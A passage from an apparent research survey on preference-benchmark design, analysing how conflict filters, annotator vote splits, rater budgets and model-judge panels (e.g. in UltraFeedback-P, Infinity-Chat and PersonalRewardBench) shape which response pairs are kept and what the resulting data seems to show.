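| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 19.2% |

The two rates for length add up to 100 percent because they come from the same scores. A user who wants more detail agrees with the helpfulness user on most pairs, while a user who wants less disagrees on most of them. A designer who wants disagreement over length can find plenty in HelpSteer, but only by assuming that some users count length against a response. Poddar and colleagues introduce their paper with one user who wants detailed answers and another who wants concise ones, but UltraFeedback-P can't represent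 either because UltraFeedback has no length criterion.

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a pair as conflicting if any two criteria favoured different responses. In HelpSteer, 11.9 percent of pairs conflicted with three criteria, 15.9 percent with four and 17.9 percent with all five. Adding a criterion can't remove conflicts from a fixed set of pairs, so the rate for all five should be at least as high as the 22.6 percent that Tsoi and Dönmez found for helpfulness and verbosity alone. It is lower, so the two studies must have counted over different pairs, perhaps because they treated ties or long responses differently. A conflict rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report which pairs they left out.

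Li and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 53.8 percent of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. (Their download link leads to PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, another safety dataset.) A more useful answer to a risky question is often more dangerous, so a high rate is unsurprising. Many of these pairs may be poor examples of reasonable disagreement, because a designer might reject any weighting of the two criteria that favours a dangerous answer.

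Both studies measured conflict because it can interfere with training. When Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicting pairs in their training data to 90 percent, one method produced models hardly better than the untrained one. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether the conflict rate predicts when a chat model can improve on two criteria at once, and on HelpSteer it mostly did. On UltraFeedback, the conflict rates were moderate, but no model improved on both criteria. Those models had begun to write long, repetitive answers, and blocking the repetition raised both scores, so the failure is only weak evidence that the criteria themselves conflict.

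### How simulated users can mislead

Users who put all their weight on one criterion make disagreement look more common than it is among people who care about several. For example, UF-P-2 would keep a pair in which A scores three points higher than B on helpfulness and one point lower on honesty, even though B wins only if honesty gets more than three quarters of the weight.

A designer can avoid this by simulating moderate users, such as one who puts 60 percent of the weight on helpfulness and one who puts 60 percent on honesty. These two users disagree only when the ratio of one response's lead on helpfulness to the other's lead on honesty is between 2/3 and 3/2. On a five-point scale, the leads must be equal, or one must be three points and the other four. However, this rule still keeps pairs in which each response leads by only one point, where a small scoring mistake can create the conflict.

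Such mistakes matter because GPT-4 produced every score in UltraFeedback. Suppose that helpfulness and honesty always truly favour the same response, but that GPT-4 names the wrong winner 10 percent of the time on each, independently. The two criteria would then appear to conflict in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18$ percent of pairs, about the rate that Tsoi and Dönmez measured. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the conflicts in UltraFeedback are real or errors. GPT-4 may also have made the opposite mistake by giving a response it liked high marks on everything, which would hide real conflicts. Asking people to rescore a random sample of both kept and dropped pairs would reveal both problems.

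Whole-number scores also produce many ties. At a conflict rate of 18.1 percent, the 4,000 pairs in UF-P-2 would come from about 22,000 pairs with a winner on both criteria. That would be a third of the pool, and the other two thirds would be tied on at least one criterion. This estimate is rough, since the two studies may have used different pairs from UltraFeedback. If it is close, most pairs dropped out because the scale was too coarse to separate the responses, not because the users agreed. Some of these pairs may contain a small but real difference in honesty that an honesty user would care about. A finer scale would recover such pairs, but it would also count meaningless differences as wins unless the designer required a minimum lead.

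Finally, two criteria may measure nearly the same thing. Honesty and truthfulness sound alike, and if their scores always favour the same response, two of the users in UF-P-4 have the same preferences. When both disagree with the helpfulness user and the fourth user is undecided, a user-blind model can score 67 percent on that pair of responses by siding with the duplicates. Merging the duplicates into one user would lower that to 50 percent without any change to the responses. A designer can look for duplicates by measuring the conflict rate between every two criteria. In HelpSteer, the 2.7 percent conflict rate between helpfulness and correctness suggests that they should not count as separate users. The published rates for UltraFeedback compare each criterion only with helpfulness, so they don't show how much honesty and truthfulness overlap.

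## Filtering by split votes among annotators or model judges

A designer can also ignore the criteria and, if several people have voted on each pair in a source pool, keep only the pairs on which they split. This finds disagreement that no one would have predicted from a list of criteria, but a few votes often misrepresent how a population divides. Human votes also cost money, so some designers collect votes from language-model judges instead.

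### Measuring how far a vote splits

Suppose $n$ annotators vote on a pair, $a$ of them for response A and $b$ for response B, and let $p = a/n$. Designers commonly use four measures of disagreement:

- Entropy is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It measures how hard it is to guess the vote of an annotator picked at random, and runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split.
- Gini impurity is $1-p^2-(1-p)^2$. It is the chance that two votes drawn at random differ, if the same vote can come up twice.
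- Pairwise disagreement is $ab/\binom{n}{2}$. It is the share of all possible couples of annotators who voted differently.
- Minority share is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

For a 3–2 vote, the entropy is $-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4 = 0.97$ and the Gini impurity is $1-0.36-0.16 = 0.48$. Five annotators form ten pairs, of which $3 \times 2 = 6$ disagree, so pairwise disagreement is 0.60. The minority share is 0.40.

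| Vote | Entropy | Gini impurity | Pairwise disagreement | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If every pair has the same number of votes, all four measures rank the pairs in the same order, so a designer who keeps the most disputed tenth will get the same benchmark with any of them. The choice matters when the number of annotators varies, as it does in HelpSteer2. A 2–1 vote is more disputed than a 3–2 vote according to pairwise disagreement, but less disputed according to the other three measures. Averaged over many panels, pairwise disagreement equals the chance that two people from the population disagree, whatever the panel's size. Gini impurity underestimates that chance by a third with three annotators and by a fifth with five.

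The choice also matters when annotators can say how strongly they prefer a response. If 13 people call response A much better than B and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy of their answers is almost 1, the same as if 13 people preferred A and 12 preferred B. A designer who wants examples where annotators prefer different responses should merge "much better" and "slightly better" before computing entropy.

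### Twenty-five votes on each pair

Most preference datasets have too few votes per pair for these measures to be reliable. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes per pair in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of open-ended requests. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the responses in each of 10 pairs, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. In each comparison, annotators could say that either response was much better or slightly better, or that the two were similar.

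The 2,296 annotators gave about 14 judgments each, so the data are useful for studying how people divide over each pair, but not for learning much about any one person's tastes. MultiPref has many pairs per annotator but few votes per pair, which makes it better suited to studying individual tastes.

To find the most disputed pairs, Jiang and colleagues used the formula

$$D = 1-\frac{\max(C_A,C_B)+0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_A+C_B+C_{\text{tie}}},$$

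where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the numbers of people who preferred each response and $C_{\text{tie}}$ is the number who called them similar. The formula gives half of each tie to either side and then takes the minority share. A 3–2 vote scores 0.4, and an even split scores 0.5, the highest possible value. But if all 25 people call the responses similar, $D$ is also 0.5. The measure therefore can't distinguish a pair that divides people from one that nobody has a preference about.

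This is a practical concern for open-ended prompts because different models often answer them alike. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write metaphors about time, the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Annotators shown two river metaphors may well have no preference. A designer looking for conflict could require a minimum number of votes on each side, such as eight of 25 votes.

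Even the strictest version of the filter kept 60 percent of the 500 pairs, so the "disputed" group may include many pairs on which most people agreed.

### Checking the result with other measures

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models predict people's judgments less well when annotators disagree. They compared the average human rating of each response with the scores of six reward models and four judge configurations, including versions based on GPT-4o. Across all 750 responses, the average correlation was 0.330 for the reward models and 0.305 for the judges. They then selected the most disputed responses by six measures, and the table shows the correlations for the top 60.

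| How the 60 responses were chosen | Reward models | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all five answers | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| Entropy after merging answers into three groups | 0.081 | 0.121 |
| Gini impurity | 0.129 | 0.216 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.129 | 0.216 |
| Share outside the most common answer | 0.322 | 0.281 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.168 | 0.326 |

The table only partly supports Jiang and colleagues' description of their findings as consistent across measures. When they selected responses by the share of people who did not give the most common answer, the reward models' correlation hardly fell, and among the 30 most disputed responses it was 0.378, higher than on the full set. With only 60 responses, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.13, so some of the differences between rows may be noise.

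Two of the six measures are also effectively the same. With 25 ratings per response, pairwise disagreement is always 25/24 times the Gini impurity, so the two measures select the same responses apart from ties.

Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, adds no information either. If chance agreement is computed from the whole dataset, it is the same for every response, and kappa ranks the responses just as Gini impurity does. If it is computed from each response's own ratings, kappa is the same for every response on which people disagree at all. In a 3–2 vote, for example, observed agreement is 0.40 and chance agreement is 0.52, so kappa is $(0.40-0.52)/(1-0.52) = -0.25$. A 4–1 vote gives $(0.60-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, which is also −0.25. The kappa row differs from the Gini row, which suggests that the second method was used. If so, the 60 responses were close to an arbitrary sample.

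Some of the fall in correlation comes from the way the comparison is made. When people's ratings of a response are spread across the whole scale, their average lands near the middle, so the most disputed responses all have similar averages. A model's correlation with those averages would then drop even if it judged disputed responses as well as any others. The 25 votes per pair help a designer find contested examples, but they are weaker evidence that models are especially bad at judging them.

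### How many apparent splits are real

With only a few votes, many pairs will look contested by accident. Suppose a source pool has 1,000 pairs. On 800 of them, 90 percent of the population prefers the same response, and on the other 200 the population is evenly divided. If four people vote on each pair and a fraction $p$ of the population prefers A, the chance of a 2–2 vote is

$$6p^2(1-p)^2.$$

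If four annotators vote independently, the chance of a 2–2 split is 37.5 percent for an evenly divided pair and 4.9 percent for a pair with a 90 percent majority. Suppose a pool has 200 pairs of the first kind and 800 of the second. A designer who keeps only the 2–2 votes gets, on average, $200 \times 0.375 = 75$ divided pairs and $800 \times 0.0486 \approx 39$ settled ones, so 66 percent of the 114 kept pairs are divided. Settled pairs make up the other 34 percent because the pool had four times as many of them.

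With ten votes, the designer can keep every pair whose votes split 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4. A divided pair has a 65.6 percent chance of such a split, compared with 1.3 percent for a settled pair. The benchmark then has about 141 pairs, and 93 percent of them are truly divided.

The designer can get this benefit without paying for ten votes on every pair. One way is to collect four votes per pair, discard the unanimous pairs, and collect six more votes on each remaining pair. The final row of the table shows the result if the designer then keeps the pairs with totals from 4–6 to 6–4.

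| Rule | Votes collected | Divided pairs kept | Settled pairs kept | Share truly divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes, keep 2–2 | 4,000 | 75 | 39 | 66% |
| Ten votes, keep 4–6 to 6–4 | 10,000 | 131 | 10 | 93% |
| Four votes, then six more unless unanimous | 6,700 | 123 | 9 | 93% |

The two-stage rule uses a third fewer votes than the ten-vote rule and loses only about eight divided pairs. Collecting more votes only for pairs that split 2–2 would save votes, but it would not be worthwhile because it would discard 125 of the 200 divided pairs at the start.

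These percentages depend heavily on how common divided pairs are. If the pool contained 50 divided pairs instead of 200, only 29 percent of the 2–2 votes would come from them, and the figure for ten votes would fall to 73 percent. A pool of mostly factual questions therefore needs more votes per pair than a pool of mostly creative writing.

Real pools also contain pairs between these two extremes. If 70 percent of people prefer A, ten votes will fall between 4–6 and 6–4 about a third of the time. Whether including such a pair is a mistake depends on how much disagreement the designer wants. Even with 25 votes, the standard error for an evenly split pair is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 50/50 split from a 60/40 one.

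The votes used to select a pair shouldn't also be used to estimate how people divide over it. Every pair kept by the 2–2 rule has a recorded minority share of 50 percent, but in this example a new panel would average about 36 percent, so the designer needs fresh votes to measure the division. More votes can't show why a population splits, so some pairs still need the repeated judgments described earlier.

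### Dividing a budget between pairs and raters

A designer with a budget of 10,000 votes could collect ten on each of 1,000 pairs or one on each of 10,000. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies which allocation makes it easiest to tell a better model from a worse one.

Their study simulated ratings based on five sets of human labels. These cover whether comments are toxic (Toxicity), chatbot conversations are safe (DICES) and posts are offensive (D3code), plus two questions about tweets on jobs. For each item, the simulator draws a distribution of human answers. It then draws the human ratings and the answers of a good model, A, from that distribution, and the answers of a worse model, B, from a mixture of the same distribution and random noise. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and tested whether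 each combination was enough to reliably detect that A was better.

The answer depended mainly on the scoring metric. Accuracy compares only the most common model and human answers, while total variation compares the full distributions. If people split 60/40 and a model's answers split 80/20, the model is right under accuracy, but its total variation distance is $|0.8-0.6|+|0.2-0.4| = 0.4$.

The next table shows the smallest budget at which the difference was significant at the 5 percent level when B's mixture was 30 percent noise. It also shows the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

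| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were usually best. Extra raters make the most common answer more reliable for both models, so B's noise no longer shows in its majority answer. On a fixed budget, they also reduce the number of items that can be rated. In one example with 2,500 ratings from the Toxicity distribution, A scored higher than B in 86 percent of simulations with one rater per item, but in 23 percent with 250 raters on each of ten items. Many of the remaining simulations were probably ties.

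For total variation, the best results came from 40 to 240 raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that designers often need more than ten. It also concludes that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item suits the metric.

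These allocations are unsuitable for direct use in a real benchmark because they cover so few items. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover eight comments, and at 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. That can be enough to detect a difference in the simulator, where B is noisy in the same way on every item. A real preference model may do well on recipes and badly on medical advice, and eight prompts would not reveal that.

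Whether many raters are best also depends on the statistical measure. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval on total variation instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters fell to between one and eight on the same five datasets. They did not validate the results with newly collected data because it would have cost too much, and their simulator does not cover models that output probabilities. Reward models output probabilities, so the findings may not apply to them unchanged.

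Two other studies support changing the recommendation, but in opposite directions. *Forest vs Tree* draws each item's ratings separately, but in practice the same person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) includes this consistency in its simulations, which raised both the necessary budget and the best number of raters. For DICES, the best number rose from 40 to 100 under a metric based on average error. For the toxicity data, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches.

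*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) instead favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. Studies with one rating per document ranked the systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents. But the data had only three ratings per item, so this result doesn't show what would happen with ten or 25.

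These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies were designed for different purposes. A designer ranking preference models by how often they match a recorded choice should generally spend the budget on more pairs rather than more votes per pair. Testing whether models predict a 60/40 split requires many votes on each pair. Selecting contested pairs does too, whatever the final metric, because the selection rule acts on each pair separately. Mistakes that lead the designer to keep settled pairs don't cancel out.

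### How PersonalRewardBench uses model judges

Collecting ten human votes on each of tens of thousands of pairs is expensive, and the original Chatbot Arena users are no longer available to ask. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to find contested pairs for PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that adapt to individual users.

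They started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and the scored responses in PRISM. From PRISM they made every possible pair of responses to a prompt and dropped pairs whose scores were less than 10 percent apart. They then applied three filters to both datasets:

1. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, because a personalised reward model needs some of a user's choices to learn from and others to be tested on.
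2. GPT-4o-mini removed prompts and responses that did not suit personalisation.
3. Five language models judged each remaining pair, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the judges agreed.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena pairs | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM pairs | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33,000 | 13,383 | 68,371 | 1,396 |
| At least five pairs per user | 10,092 | 1,004 | 52,580 | 1,294 |
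| Suitable for personalisation | 3,927 | 353 | 26,663 | 734 |
| Judges not unanimous | 1,338 | 131 | 16,705 | 720 |

The finished benchmark keeps 4 percent of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 24 percent of the PRISM pairs. (The paper's summary of the final data gives 723 PRISM users, which matches its split into training and test groups.)

The second filter tests for disagreement most directly. It prompts GPT-4o-mini with the question, "Could two completely reasonable people disagree on which of these responses is better?" The filter is meant to keep creative requests, recommendations and explanations that can vary in depth or tone. It is meant to remove translations, reformatting, questions with one correct answer, and prompts that only test what a model can do, as well as response pairs in which one answer is nonsense or the two differ only trivially.

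Under one instruction, GPT-4o-mini has to reject pairs of responses that differ only in completeness or factual correctness, with no subjective variation. This makes sense if one answer leaves out something essential, but it causes difficulty for a benchmark on brevity and completeness. If A differs from B only in covering two more points, people may still disagree about which is better, because some would rather read the shorter answer. GPT-4o-mini also has to accept pairs that differ in level of detail, so it must decide whether extra material is a matter of taste or makes the answer better.

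To improve the filter, Ryan and colleagues labelled 100 Chatbot Arena examples by hand and divided them into 20 for training, 30 for development and 50 for testing. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the filter's accuracy from 77 to 83 percent. Neither figure equals a whole number of correct answers out of 50, but 23 and 25 out of 30 round to these percentages. If the figures come from the 30 development examples, the improvement amounts to two examples, and even on all 100 it would be only six. The improved filter still misclassifies about one example in six, judged against the researchers' own opinions about what reasonable people might dispute.

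### What unanimous judges remove

The main text and the appendix describe the third filter differently. According to the main text, the filter keeps pairs on which five model judges have "high disagreement", which suggests that the examples are controversial. According to the appendix, each judge saw the responses in both orders, giving ten judgments per pair, and the researchers removed only the pairs on which all five judges agreed. A pair with nine judgments for A and one for B therefore stays in, although most people would call that strong agreement.

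A little inconsistency is enough to keep such a pair. If each judgment independently favours A 95 percent of the time, all ten will favour A for $0.95^{10} \approx 60$ percent of these pairs, and the other 40 percent will stay. Position bias in one judge can have the same effect. If that judge picks whichever response comes first, it votes once for each response, and the pair stays even if the other four judges always favour A.

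The appendix more accurately calls this step a quality filter. Some models in the two datasets were much weaker than others, and occasionally one response answered the question while the other was nonsense. Users also sometimes clicked the wrong response. Checking whether the judges are unanimous is a reasonable way to find the obvious cases, but the pairs left after removing them are not necessarily contested.

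The appendix also does not make clear whether the filter removes every unanimous pair. It describes the removed cases as "100% accurate", which suggests that all the judges agreed with the user's choice. But it also calls them "too obvious or adversarial", and an adversarial choice would be one that every judge contradicted. If the filter removes only the pairs where all the judges agreed with the user, the benchmark keeps every pair in which the user accidentally clicked the wrong response and all the judges picked the other one.

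People may disagree even when the model judges are unanimous. For example, this filter removed a request for films like the video game Factorio. One response may have been nonsense, but people often disagree about good recommendations. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-72B and two closely related Llama models, all released in 2024. If this filter removed all unanimous pairs, the judges were unanimous on 66 percent of the Chatbot Arena pairs that the second filter had selected because reasonable people might disagree about them.

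### Why judge disagreement is weak evidence

People on a panel usually split because they want different things or because some of them made mistakes. A panel of models can also split because one judge lacks a fact that another has, is affected by the order of the responses, or misreads a long instruction. For example, model judges may split on a difficult legal question because two of them lack the relevant legal knowledge, even though every user would want the correct answer.

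Models also agree for reasons that have little to do with how people would vote. They learn from overlapping text and often from one another's answers, so they can share preferences and mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* reported that a language-model judge named a winner about as often on pairs that split annotators as on undisputed ones. If five judges share that tendency, a filter that drops the pairs they agree on will remove many that divide people.

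In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. The items came from three datasets with 100 human labels per item. Together, the nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

The standard formula for the effective number of votes from $n$ equally correlated judges is

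$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Two effective votes from nine judges correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.44. With the same correlation, five judges would be worth 1.8 votes, and asking them again with the responses swapped would mainly reveal position effects. Natural language inference is not a preference task, so the exact numbers may not apply to PersonalRewardBench. But agreement between people's tastes is at least as hard to infer from two votes as agreement about logic.

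A weak signal makes filtering much less effective, as the earlier example of 1,000 pairs shows. The best reward models in *Diverging Preferences* ranked a strongly split pair above another pair 62 to 65 percent of the time. A judge panel with similar skill might split on 62 percent of the 200 divided pairs and 38 percent of the 800 settled ones. Keeping every split would give 428 pairs, of which 29 percent divide people, compared with 20 percent in the source pool and 66 percent after filtering by four human votes. Newer judges might do better, but finding out requires comparing them with people.

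Neither source of PersonalRewardBench allows a good comparison between splits among the judges and disagreement among users, because only the person who wrote the prompt chose between the two responses. If the judges split and that person picked A, we don't know whether another user would have picked B. There is indirect evidence that many of the retained pairs have a generally preferred response. A reward model given no information about the user picked the recorded winner on 71 percent of the Chatbot Arena pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if people were evenly divided.

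A designer could test a judge panel on Infinity-Chat's 500 comparisons, each with 25 human votes, by checking whether the judges split more often on pairs with many votes on both sides than on pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way or called similar. If they split much more often on the contested pairs, the panel can do the first round of screening on a similar source pool. People should still vote on the pairs the panel selects and on a random sample of those it rejects, because otherwise a contested pair on which all the judges agree would never reach a human annotator.

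## How filtering changes the mix of examples

The pairs that a filter removes for showing agreement usually differ from the remaining pairs in other ways too. They may cover different subjects, come from different people, or show a different relationship between the criteria. Someone who studies only the finished benchmark can easily mistake these effects of the filter for facts about responses or users.

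### A trade-off that comes from the filter

Suppose a designer scores a large source pool for clarity and warmth. Let $x_1$ be response A's lead over B on clarity and $x_2$ its lead on warmth. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and they are independent. Their correlation is therefore zero, and the clearer response is also the warmer one half the time.

The designer now keeps only criterion conflicts, so every remaining pair has one positive and one negative difference. The filter doesn't change how large the differences are, only which signs occur together. The means stay at 0 and the standard deviations at 1. The average size of a standard normal number, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the correlation becomes

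$$-E|x_1|\,E|x_2| = -\frac{2}{\pi} \approx -0.64.$$

The filter removed every pair in which one answer was both clearer and warmer than the other, so clearer answers in the benchmark seem to be less warm. A researcher might mistake this effect of the filter for evidence that chat models struggle to write answers that are both clear and warm.

Selecting a subset of the possible outcomes can create a correlation that doesn't exist among all of them. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's bias, and *Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes such a correlation as a "selection artefact".

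The filter also brings the two responses closer together overall. A person who weights both criteria equally picks A when $x_1 + x_2$ is positive. Filtering reduces the standard deviation of this sum, a measure of its typical size, from $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ in the pool to $\sqrt{2-4/\pi} \approx 0.85$ in the benchmark. In every benchmark pair, each response's lead on one criterion offsets at least part of its deficit on the other, so fewer pairs have a response that is much better overall.

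### How many conflicts to expect

In real source pools, most criteria are positively correlated, because a good answer tends to be good in several ways. If the two differences are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs with a conflict is

$$\frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

We can see why by drawing the two criteria as two directions on a page, separated by the angle $\theta$ whose cosine is $\rho$. Each pair is an arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction, and A's lead on a criterion is how far the arrow extends in that criterion's direction. The leads have opposite signs when the arrow falls in either of two wedges, each $\theta$ wide, which together cover $2\theta$ of the circle's $2\pi$.

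The same geometry gives the correlation and the typical size of the sum after filtering.

| Correlation in the pool | Share of conflicts | Correlation among conflicts | Typical sum in the pool | Typical sum among conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.64 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.56 | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 20% | −0.52 | 1.90 | 0.49 |

The correlation among conflicts hardly depends on the pool. As $\rho$ approaches 1, this correlation approaches −0.5, so even two criteria that measure almost the same thing look opposed in a benchmark made only of conflicts. This happens with the helpfulness and honesty users of UltraFeedback-P. Based on the conflict rate that Tsoi and Dönmez measured, these criteria favour the same response in about 82 percent of UltraFeedback's untied pairs, but in none of the pairs in the two-user benchmark.

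The formula is only approximate for scores from 1 to 5, because they are not normally distributed and often tie. It still gives a rough estimate of how many false conflicts scoring errors add. If errors lower a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.5, the share of conflicts rises from 20 to 33 percent.

### A rule that favours conflict without mentioning it

A selection rule can favour conflicts even if its designer never asks for them. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied active learning, in which software chooses the examples whose labels should teach a model most, as a way to improve a chat model on several criteria at once. In each of six rounds, the chat model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs. The software then requested 300 labels, each stating which response in a pair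 was better on one criterion.

It chose the labels by scoring each combination of a pair and a criterion. The score is the gap $|q - p_k|$ multiplied by a measure of how much information the pair would add to earlier labels on that criterion. Here $q$ is the probability that A is better according to the chat model's current training, and $p_k$ is the estimated probability that criterion $k$ favours A.

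Suppose helpfulness favours A with probability 0.8 and harmlessness favours it with probability 0.2. Any value of $q$ leaves a gap of at least 0.3 from one of these probabilities. If both criteria instead favour A with probability 0.8, both gaps disappear once $q$ reaches 0.8. Training can therefore close both gaps on pairs where the criteria agree, but at least one gap remains on every pair where they conflict.

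| Dataset | Criteria | Conflicts among the selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 50–60% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 29–44% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 58–80% |

Each range covers the six rounds, averaged over three chat models. Vu and colleagues don't state how common conflicts were among all the candidates, so the table can't show how much the rule raised their share. The increase may have been very small on PKU-SafeRLHF, because two unrelated criteria would conflict in half of all pairs, and Li and colleagues found a similar rate for helpfulness and harmlessness in another safety dataset. The HelpSteer range is far above the 17.9 percent that Li and colleagues counted for the same five criteria, but their count used the original responses and human scores.

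Reward models, not people, supplied the labels in this study. Their scores have decimals and rarely tie, so a trivial difference can count as a conflict. In one example, two responses refused in the same words to give a senator's home address. One scored 1.23 for helpfulness and 12.19 for harmlessness, and the other scored 1.48 and 9.50. The two criteria favor different responses, but this pair reveals little about people's priorities.

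Many of the selected conflicts were still useful for training. When Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs from selection, the average reward fell for all three chat models on all three datasets, although the same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results. But if someone publishes the selected pairs as a preference dataset and a benchmark designer draws examples from it, the designer may overestimate how often people must choose between criteria when comparing a chat model's responses.

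### Which people remain

Requiring a minimum number of pairs per user favours the people who use a service most. Researchers on recommender systems have applied such minimums for years. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) measured their effect by removing everyone with fewer than five interactions, such as ratings or check-ins, from five datasets. The table shows three of these datasets, along with the same minimum in PersonalRewardBench.

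| Source | Users kept | Interactions or pairs kept | Average per user, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 14% | 58% | 3.2, 13.3 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 50% | 91% | 11.2, 20.4 |
| Gowalla (visits to places) | 75% | 98% | 28.7, 37.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (preference pairs) | 8% | 31% | 2.5, 10.1 |

The same minimum number of interactions per user can remove a quarter of the users from one dataset and six sevenths from another. The share of interactions kept understates this loss, because the removed users contributed few interactions. Winter had first randomly sampled at most three million interactions from each dataset, which left many users with fewer interactions and made the minimum stricter than it would have been on the full data.

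The change in users also affected test scores. Older recommendation algorithms scored higher when Winter removed light users from both the training and the test data. Most of that advantage disappeared when the test data included light users again.

Chatbot Arena's heavy users may differ from its other visitors in more than how often they vote. Ryan and colleagues note that many people come to the site to test models, and that software errors and questions about AI are the most popular subjects. These testers may be especially likely to reach five votes, though the published counts aren't enough to confirm this.

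Later studies that use a filtered benchmark include only the users left after filtering. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a personalised reward model on PersonalRewardBench and describes Chatbot Arena as a source of "realistic and diverse conversational settings". That may be true of the site, but the benchmark retains only 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena users in the original data.

### Which subjects and styles remain

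PersonalRewardBench's filters also changed the balance between its two sources. PRISM, with its controversial subjects, supplied 67 percent of the pairs before filtering and 93 percent after. Ryan and colleagues rightly report results for the two sources separately. An average over all the pairs would mostly reflect conversations about controversial subjects.

Using a classifier to select controversial prompts changes the mix of subjects further, and "controversial" has no fixed meaning. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) filtered PRISM for "inherently controversial" prompts and kept 2,262. Castricato and colleagues had kept 3,868 for PERSONA, even though they also filtered by length and punctuation.

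A classifier is likely to find famous disputes more easily than minor or local ones. Suppose a pool has 300 prompts about national politics and 300 on which people disagree about tone. If a classifier finds 90 percent of the political prompts and 30 percent of the tone prompts, the benchmark will contain 270 political prompts and 90 tone prompts. Political prompts have gone from half of the examples of disagreement to three quarters. A designer who checked only the classifier's overall detection rate, which is 60 percent, would miss this change.

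Filtering by criteria can change the style of the responses just as much. In HelpSteer, the more helpful response was the more verbose one in about 77 percent of the pairs without a tie. A designer who wants to study brevity might keep only the pairs where helpfulness conflicts with brevity, which raises that share to 100 percent. Keeping only the pairs where helpfulness conflicts with verbosity lowers it to zero.

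Changes in the mix of examples can alter what a dataset appears to show about people's preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer responses that agree with the user. A language model rated each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

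The difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes from how often paired responses differ in agreeability, not from how people chose between them. The responses differed in agreeability in 60 percent of HH-RLHF pairs and 48 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs. In both datasets, people chose the more agreeable response in 59 percent of those pairs. In Community Alignment, the responses differed in agreeability in 30 percent of pairs, and people chose the more agreeable one in 52 percent of those pairs.

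The gap also depends on what the user had claimed.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

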